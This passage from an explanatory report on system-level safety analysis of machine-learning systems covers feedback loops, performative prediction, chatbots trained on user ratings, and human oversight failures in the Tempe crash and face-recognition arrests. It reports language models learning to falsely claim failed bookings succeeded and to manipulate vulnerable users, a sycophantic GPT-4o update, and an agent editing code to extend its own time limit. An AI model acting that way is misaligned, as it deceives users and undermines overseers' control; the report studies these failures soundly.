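This finding is the study's clearest support for the system view, because testing the model could not reveal the pressure on doctors, which comes from the way officials use averages of its scores. Jatho and colleagues show only that this pressure could lead doctors to abandon patients, and they do not measure how often it does. Their list of losses does cite a state review that blamed law enforcement surveillance for encouraging abandonment.

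### What the error rates mean in use

The team's third finding concerns how often the score is wrong. The economist Angela Kilby built models from the same kinds of data as the commercial scores. Jatho and colleagues report that only 11 per cent of the patients her models scored in the top 1 per cent were true cases, and that this group contained 37 per cent of all the patients who needed help.

Among 10,000 patients, the top 1 per cent is 100 people, of whom 11 are true cases. If those 11 are 37 per cent of all cases, there are about 30 cases (11 / 0.37 ≈ 30), and the model misses 19 of them.

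| | Need help | Do not need help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11 | 89 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 9,881 | 9,900 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 98.9 per cent of these patients correctly, which is less than the 99.7 per cent that a model flagging nobody would achieve. It is still much better than chance at finding true cases. Of 100 patients it flags, 11 are true cases, whereas a random pick of 100 would include at least one only about a quarter of the time.

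The harm done by the 89 false alarms depends on what doctors do after a flag. If they talk to the patient and offer a drug that reverses overdoses, a false alarm takes a few minutes. If they stop prescribing, the 89 wrongly flagged patients lose their medicine, and the 11 correctly flagged patients may also be worse off without it. The 19 missed patients are in more danger if doctors treat a low score as proof of safety.

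However, Kilby had to find the error rates by testing models as components. STPA explained only why the errors matter.

Her figures also describe models similar to the commercial product, not the product itself. Bamboo Health (2022) cites an independent study, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, that found NarxCare to be an effective "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". The two results are compatible, because many false alarms are acceptable in an initial screener if a careful second check follows. Critics quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management* object that such products entered clinical care without rigorous external validation or regulatory approval.

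Outside researchers have tested a different opioid score, made by the health-records company Epic. According to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, they compared its predictions with what happened to 704,764 patients at 92 clinics. The system had flagged as high-risk only 185 of the more than 2,000 patients who overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder.

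Such outcomes are uncommon, which is part of the problem. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, 2 to 4 per cent of adults and adolescents are addicted to opioids. The article quotes Kilby as saying that a person's baseline risk is inherently difficult to identify. Her results imply 30 cases in 10,000, or only 0.3 per cent, so her models presumably predicted something narrower than addiction in general.

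### Changes for machine learning

Many of an ML model's effects follow from choices that developers make long before anyone uses it. Jatho and colleagues therefore treated the development team as a controller and each phase of development as a process it controls. The team's control actions include defining the problem, choosing the objective, and selecting data. The same analysis can then cover both the choice of a label, such as healthcare cost, and a doctor's decision to drop a patient.

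They also replaced duration with quantity when they analysed development. Developers can choose too many or too few inputs for the model, but it makes little sense to ask whether they chose them for too long. The substitution changes the layout of the table more than the method, because Leveson and Thomas already tell analysts to consider excessive and insufficient control actions.

The team's more substantial suggestion is to examine loops in reverse, treating the person under control as the controller. Doctors and patients adapt to a score, whereas a valve behaves the same however an engineer measures it. The team cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a patient who learns that seeing several doctors raises her score might avoid a specialist she needs, so her score would fall while her health got worse. The team says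 examining loops in reverse can expose doctors abandoning patients and pharmacists refusing them.

In 2023, Jatho and colleagues applied the same approach to an imagined police face-recognition system and identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. They divided development into three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, building the model, and monitoring it in use. In one scenario, the developers set no measure of success that considers social and ethical effects. Investigators then receive impressive accuracy figures with no warning about their limits, and trust a match too much. A witness wrongly confirms the match, and the police obtain a warrant for someone who merely resembles the suspect.

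The team had found questions about timing unhelpful for development in the drug-risk study, but they used them in this one. For example, one unsafe control action they list is defining the problem after building the model. They also found that some decisions are hazardous either way. For example, the photographs in the police database become outdated as people age if the police never update it, but an update may add photographs that are mislabelled or that someone has tampered with.

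This analysis also shares the weaknesses of the first study. It lists 21 hazards, although the handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten, and several of them, such as mislabelled photographs and operator error, are causes located in particular components. Another entry warns that a matching threshold set too low will miss true matches. This is correct if the threshold is the largest permitted difference between two faces, but wrong if it is the smallest permitted similarity. An engineer who misunderstood the entry would make false matches more likely. Jatho and colleagues say that their analysis produces scenarios like the mistaken warrant "mechanically", but people already knew that face recognition could lead the police to the wrong person.

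Rismani and colleagues drew on similar experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They applied STPA to a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns to adjust insulin doses, and software that generates storyboard images from text. A clinician makes the final decision about the babies, but the insulin program is designed to act without human approval, so the two analyses need different control structures. Image generators pose another problem because nobody can list in advance everything they might produce.

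The researchers concluded that STPA's main concepts and steps apply to all three, with adjustments for each kind of model. They say PHASE helps analysts find hazards that build up from several separate problems, and trace a harm to someone who can reduce it. Shalaleh Rismani also co-wrote the 2022 drug-risk study, and Roel Dobbe had already argued for applying Leveson's ideas to AI, so the researchers' favourable verdict is not an independent check on the method.

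## Models trained on the results of their own decisions

According to premise 4, inaccurate representations of a process are common with ML and hard to detect by testing the model alone. One reason is that an ML system often helps produce the data developers use to judge and retrain it. A company that hires with a model, for example, learns how well its recruits perform but never how well the rejected applicants would have done. If the model wrongly rejects good applicants, no later record contradicts it, so the feedback can seem to confirm the error even when every record is accurate.

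### Patrols that follow the records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple model of this process. Suppose a force has one officer and two districts, A and B, with equal crime. By chance, the records show 6 incidents in A and 4 in B. Each morning the software picks a district at random, with odds that match the records, so the officer has a 60 per cent chance of going to A. If the officer finds a crime there, the force adds a record for that district. It records nothing in the other district that day.

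Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. It works like drawing a ball from an urn with 6 red and 4 black balls, then putting it back with another of the same colour. One might expect the shares to drift towards one half, since crime is equal. But the next record comes from A with probability 0.6, which raises A's share to 7/11, and from B with probability 0.4, which lowers A's share to 6/11. On average A's share stays where it was:

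0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The same is true at every later step, so nothing pulls the share back to one half. As records accumulate, each new one changes the share less, and the share settles at a random value with a Beta(6,4) distribution. That value is above one half about 75 per cent of the time, and above 70 per cent about 27 per cent of the time. With 600 and 400 records at the start, the share would almost certainly stay close to 60 per cent, which is more predictable but no more correct. An officer who chose the district by tossing a fair coin each morning would eventually find that the two were equal.

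Now suppose that visits turn up a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should be allocated in proportion to crime, which would give B about 52 per cent of them, but in their model B eventually gets them all.

The proof does not establish how long this takes, which depends on how much history the software uses. If the force starts with equal patrols and sets each year's patrols using only the previous year's records, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth each year on average. At that rate, B gets 52 per cent of patrols in the second year, 55 per cent in the third and about 90 per cent in the 24th. If the force keeps every record, a rough calculation suggests that B reaches 90 per cent only after the file has grown billions of times longer.

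Including crimes reported by residents also slows the feedback loop, because those reports do not depend on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues modelled two Oakland neighbourhoods, the busier of which should get 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all patrols there. When residents' reports carry half the weight, the researchers' formula gives about 60 per cent, a much smaller error. This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

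In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, on Oakland's drug crime records and compared its choices with survey-based estimates of where drug users lived. In the simulation, the algorithm repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use. According to The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

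The feedback loop can arise without data on race, as it does in the urn model, so PredPol's reply to critics that its algorithm uses no such data does not address the problem. A better reply is that the simulation used no actual PredPol predictions. The Markup notes that independent studies of such products are rare because the companies have not released their raw data. The evidence for runaway patrols therefore comes from mathematics and simulation, which do not show how far patrols have drifted in any real city.

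### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes the police see but not how many crimes people commit. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

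To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 10 of every 100 borrowers in some group default at the standard rate. The bank raises the rate in line with its prediction, and each predicted default causes another half a default:

defaults = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

The bank trained its first model on loans at the standard rate, so the model predicts 10. The bank then retrains the model on each new batch of loans.

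| Model | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Second | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| After many rounds | 20 | 20 | 0 |

To the bank, the model appears to improve every time, until it looks perfectly accurate. By then defaults have doubled. The bank cannot discover this by testing the model on recent loans, because all of those borrowers paid the higher rate.

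If each predicted default causes *b* more defaults, the stable prediction is 10 / (1 − *b*), and each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from that value by *b*. With *b* = 0.5, the distance halves each time. If *b* is 1 or more, the predictions keep rising until the formula no longer applies, because at most 100 of 100 borrowers can default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let *ε* measure how far the data shift when the model's parameters change. Let *γ* measure how strongly the loss function, which scores the model's errors, curves upwards around its minimum, and let *β* limit how quickly the slope of that function can change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

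*ε* < *γ* / *β*.

For squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so *ε* must be below 1. In the bank example it is 0.5. Above the limit, retraining can fail to settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so with each retraining the model's prediction switches between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app could behave like this if it directed every driver away from a road, detected that the road was empty and then sent everyone back.

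*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a stability guarantee that requires no assumptions about how people respond. It covers learning methods with low regret, meaning that over time they do nearly as well as the best fixed choice would have done. But a stable model can still be bad for the people it affects, as the bank's final model is for its borrowers.

Choosing the model with the smallest error can make outcomes worse. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. Suppose it would land heads 70 per cent of the time if nobody made a prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts 75 per cent, and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The model with the lowest average error predicts 83 per cent, and the coin lands heads 77 per cent of the time. Its prediction is too high, but its average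 error is lower because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A lender that cared only about predictive error would have a similar reason to push doubtful borrowers into default.

### Models that learn from an audience

A language model trained on its users' approval is in a similar loop, because its answers produce the reactions that train it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and collected new ratings after every round. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

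In another setting, users asked for encouragement in harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from hints about their character, and it gave everyone else proper advice. A tester who tried it with ordinary users would probably have missed the problem. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery) often showed no deterioration. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

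Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected harm and decided how the simulated users would react, so their results show what can happen, not how often it does. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, left more to the audience. They had two open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. Each model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. The second method gave these results:

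| Percentage of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

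Nine of the ten figures rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking increase was in disinformation on the social media task, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, an increase of 188.6 per cent. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised deception by only 5.7 per cent. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more sales, so more deception did not always mean many more sales.

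The gain in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not punish false claims. Real customers can return a product, although their complaints arrive later than their clicks. El and Zou also ran only a single pass of training, so their results show which way training pushes the model but not where repeated rounds would lead.

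Some deception occurs without training on the results of past decisions. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents competed in simulated bidding, and their deception rate was above 84 per cent before they had learned anything from earlier rounds. Explicitly permitting GPT-5 to deceive increased the number of falsehoods in its bids but not how often it won.

### What happened in real products

Meta has tested this kind of training on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji. They then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million live prompts.

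| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every reply. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so weighting hearts heavily produced just 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, along with about 2,080 extra replies containing "bye".

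The model that predicted hearts worked as intended. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts, so a test of that model alone would have given no cause for concern. The harm was mild, and the researchers noticed it because they read the replies as well as counting the hearts.

OpenAI noticed a more serious case only after release. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

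OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. But thumbs ratings are among the measures OpenAI uses in such trials, so the trial partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and their judgement was more useful because it did not come from the same signal.

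A third deployment is the closest real counterpart to El and Zou's sales task. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write advertisements that people would click on. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those with the new model got clicks on about 3.3 per cent of views, compared with about 3.1 per cent for those with an older model, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent. The researchers measured clicks, views and the number of ads, so the trial cannot show whether the advertisements became less truthful. They also trained the model only once, on past data, and advertisers chose which texts to publish. The researchers suggest training on the results of AI-written ads, which would create a feedback loop.

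These deployments confirm that training on an audience's reactions can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not want. None showed the runaway growth seen in the urn, and in two of them the developers noticed the problem and responded.

A model can acquire most of its sycophancy from ordinary text and example answers, before developers train it on preferences between answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

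*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory compatible with this. It proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. Preference data need not have that property, and the data for the models that Yang and colleagues tested may often have lacked it. Yang and colleagues also did not study training on live users' ratings, so their results do not rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o.

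### Would better data solve the problem?

A critic could argue that these are all data problems, because the police have a biased sample, the bank has the wrong training set and Meta has a poor measure of satisfaction. On this view, developers should fix the data or the model and leave the rest of the system alone.

The critic is largely right about the urn. Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the records before the software uses them, leaving the software itself unchanged. The filter discards a larger share of the records from districts that officers visit more often. If officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and find a crime on one visit in ten in both, they record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B leaves 9 from each, so the software's estimate correctly shows equal crime in the two districts. In simulations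 the filter brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right shares, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

But using the filter requires knowing how likely officers were to visit each district, which the crime records do not show. Officers must also make some visits to every district, because no filter can recover crimes that nobody had a chance to record. Ensign and colleagues warn that the filter might stop working if discovered and reported crimes do not track true crime rates, and cite considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area.

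The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac worked on the simulation, argues in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that even representative crime data would become unrepresentative once police applied the algorithm. The developer has to keep correcting the data for the effect of patrols as long as the police follow the predictions.

The bank's problem is harder to treat as a sampling problem, because its records of the loans it made are complete and correct. To learn that the higher rate causes defaults, it would have to offer some randomly chosen borrowers the standard rate and compare the two groups. It would find 10 defaults per 100 borrowers at the standard rate and 20 per 100 at the higher rate. Even then, the bank would have to change what it charges, because a more accurate model would not prevent the extra defaults.

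For chatbots, the critic can point to a company that designed its reward more carefully. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, compared rewards for Ash, a mental health chatbot. In simulated conversations, rewarding the chatbot when users agreed with it made users agree more and show fewer signs of distress, but they also wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were revealing less. Rewarding long messages instead drew out more distress and rumination. A reward that combined 26 signals avoided both problems. In a live trial, training with the combined reward made users more likely to keep coming back over the long term, and the researchers' markers of therapeutic progress also improved.

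This is good evidence that a better reward can prevent some of the harm. However, the researchers found the flaws in the simpler rewards by simulating how users would respond over a whole conversation, and testing single replies would not have revealed them. The combined reward also had problems when they used it to train the model directly by reinforcement learning. Replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and simulated users disengaged more often, although the reward penalised disengagement.

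## People who act on a model's output

Organisations that use ML often rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. The nurse on the invented ward can visit a patient with a low score, and a doctor can overrule a drug-risk score. Both are controllers whose understanding of the process depends partly on what the machine shows them, so to catch a mistake they need another source of information and enough time to act on it.

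### Trust, vigilance and alarms

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and let it replace one's own judgement. The nurse would show this bias if they saw a patient struggling to breathe but skipped them because the display read 35.

Loss of vigilance, also called automation complacency, occurs when a person stops watching a machine closely because it seldom fails. For example, a nurse might stop checking whether a model's scores are still changing. But a nurse who ignores alerts trusts the machine too little, perhaps because the last nine alarms were false.

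The remedies can conflict. An extra alarm may help someone whose attention has drifted, but it adds to the alarms that another nurse already ignores. Showing the evidence behind a score may reduce automation bias, but only in people who look at it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on complacency in air traffic control, aviation and shipping. It concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse at it as the automation improves.

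Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km and the driver catches 95 per cent of these errors. One error then goes uncaught every 200,000 km. Engineers make the system ten times as reliable, so it errs every 100,000 km. If the driver grows complacent and catches only half the errors, one still goes uncaught every 200,000 km. If the driver catches none, uncaught errors are twice as frequent as before the improvement.

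### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted its own self-driving system to a Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed how the software had classified Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
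|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

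The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, none of which seemed to be crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators often encountered people doing so.

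The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent manoeuvre. The operator got no alert during that second. After the delay, the car would brake firmly only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, leaving any hard braking to the operator. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

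Uber's limits on braking probably mattered more than the one-second wait. The software could not brake harder than 7 m/s², and it could increase braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. When it registered the emergency, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to 50 or 55 km/h. The Volvo's brakes could slow it at about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop from 70 km/h in about 21 metres.

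Even a less drastic slowdown might have saved Herzberg. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 64 centimetres to clear the car. That would have taken about half a second.

The Volvo came with automatic brakes that could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British research centre, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

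The operator could probably have prevented the crash as well. Nothing blocked her view, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked up from the final glance about a second before impact. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road without incident.

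Each of Uber's choices is easier to defend if another part of the system reliably catches errors. Delaying the brakes makes sense if an alert operator is ready to use them, and turning off Volvo's system makes sense if Uber's can replace it. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the crew from two people to one because a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, which makes sense if one person can do both jobs and keep watching the road. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and may in turn have been relying on the car.

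The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have affected, as contributing factors. Macrae analysed 48 reports on the crash and grouped the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural domains. His framework is a useful reminder to look beyond the operator, but it is weaker evidence that such accidents have social causes, because he analysed a single crash and deliberately drew on theories that already emphasise those causes.

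The crash also has a good component-level explanation. Uber simulated it with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. If the simulation is right, repairing the software alone would have prevented the death, which counts against the strong reading. But leaving Volvo's automatic braking system on would probably have prevented it too, and so would an attentive operator. The question of which part, if repaired, would have prevented the crash therefore has at least three answers.

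### A match and a witness

Wrongful arrests can also happen when several safeguards depend on one another. In January 2023 an armed man in Detroit stole a car from a driver who had spent several hours with a woman he did not know. The police suspected the woman of helping the thief. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) records how they came to arrest Porcha Woodruff instead:

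1. On 1 February the detective in charge, LaShauntia Oliver, requested a face recognition search using stills from a petrol station's security video.
2. The next day the search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it.
3. On 3 February the victim picked out an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff from a set of six. Oliver asked whether he was sure, and he said yes.
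4. On 4 February Oliver requested a warrant. A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.
5. On 16 February officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Oliver realised as soon as she saw her that she could not be the woman in the video.

Oliver told her superior, who instructed her to ask about Woodruff's alibi. She tried to reach the prosecutor but was unable to. She then told the magistrate at the hearing that the police had the wrong person, but the magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff was released that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges remained in place for another 19 days.

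Besides Oliver, seven people had a chance to stop the error before the arrest, but their checks were far from independent. The software looks for faces that resemble the one in the image, so an innocent person it finds will probably resemble the culprit. A witness is then likely to choose that person because of the resemblance.

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens a witness's evidence. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a suspect is guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect's photograph 60 per cent of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up do, witnesses might pick them 5 per cent of the time. After a pick, the probability of guilt is

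(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75 per cent.

But if the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 40 per cent of the time, the probability is only

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27 per cent.

The witness may be equally confident in both cases. A detective who does not account for the resemblance will treat the second pick as much stronger evidence than it is.

The software may have done what its makers intended, listing similar faces. If the woman in the video was not in the police database, all 73 candidates were wrong. A better component could still have helped. The image was poor and a hat hid the woman's forehead, so a program that rejected poor images might have ended the search.

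The police also had information that did not depend on the woman's face. The victim said the woman was called Trinidad, as did a man whom officers had arrested in the stolen car. He added that he and the woman were Facebook friends. Detroit has since banned officers from seeking a warrant based on a face recognition lead and a line-up without additional, independent evidence.

It is less clear that Oliver showed automation bias. She said she requested the warrant because the victim had picked Woodruff from the line-up and Woodruff had a criminal record, so she may have trusted the victim more than the software. Woodruff sued her, and in August 2025 the judge ruled in Oliver's favour but called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". The judge did not decide whether face recognition had tainted the line-up, because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to make that argument. The lawyer told Michigan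 Public (2025) that he planned to appeal.

A pending lawsuit in Florida describes a clearer case of automation bias. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features" and the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification. Such a score measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

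The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon's photograph and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. She had earlier said the suspect was a regular customer, which was unlikely for a man who lived so far away. The ACLU also alleges that the officer left this out of his warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and a search of licence plate records that found no trace of his vehicles. If the officer knew these facts pointed to Dillon's innocence and hid them, too much trust in the machine does not fully explain his conduct. No court has tested these claims yet.

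The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches the police ran and how many mistakes never became public.

### What a supervisor needs

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines human oversight of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and argues that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it.

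Their conditions also help to explain the two cases above:

| Condition | Operator in Tempe | Detective in Detroit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Uber had trained her in the system's limits. | The police kept no clear record of how 73 candidates became one. |
| Observation | She had a clear view of the road, but no sign that the software was struggling. | She had seen the video, but did not meet Woodruff until after the arrest. |
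| Control | She could brake or steer at any time. | She could not cancel the warrant. |
| Timely intervention | She looked up about a second before impact. | She recognised the mistake at once, but too late to prevent the arrest. |

The operator had nearly everything she needed but was not paying attention. Oliver, the detective, was attentive but got the decisive information late and had little power to act on it. Training her to be more sceptical of software might have helped before the arrest, but it would not have got Woodruff released any sooner.

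AI agents are harder to observe because they choose their own steps. Passi and Singh cite The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that runs experiments by itself. When some of its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished result could easily have missed this.

People can catch such problems under better conditions, as researchers in the biology laboratory do. They set repeatable tasks and examine the results, logs and failures afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously. This has revealed shortcuts and misaligned data behind work that looked complete. However, these researchers specialise in testing agents, and an office worker who has to approve an agent's actions between other tasks may do much worse. Passi and Singh do not measure how many errors either kind of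 supervisor catches, so their study is better evidence of why oversight fails than of how often it does.

Even professional facial examiners have an average error rate of about 30 per cent on simulated face recognition tasks, according to the ACLU's complaint.

### Is it operator error?

In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 directly to human error. This finding is a good reason to automate driving, but also a reason to doubt a design that relies on a human to correct the automation.

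Leveson argues that human error is a product of the environment people work in, so preventing it means changing that environment. The Tempe crash is some evidence for this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars. It dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the other nine. The fatal crash still happened in March 2018, which suggests that the problem went beyond a few careless people.

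Still, nothing about the job forced the operator to stream a television show, and Uber's training covered the company's ban on phones. Leveson's claim is easier to test if it is stated as a prediction that changing the job will reduce errors more than replacing the people who do it.

Blaming the operator can also protect those who designed the job. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers. Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, makes a related argument that AI failures should be investigated like air crashes, by looking for causes throughout the system without assigning blame.

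Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator in 2020, but she fits Elish's description only partly, because she could have stopped the car and had a duty to watch the road. Oliver fits it better in one respect, because she was the only defendant left in Woodruff's lawsuit when the judge ruled, even though many others had contributed to the arrest and Oliver had tried to undo it. But the judge did not hold her liable.

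Human oversight has some value, because trained people do catch machines' mistakes. Even the Tempe operator took control within three seconds when the car warned her, about 19 minutes before the crash, that the self-driving system was switching off. Looking at Woodruff gave Oliver information that did not come from the software, and that was enough to reveal an error several reviewers had missed.

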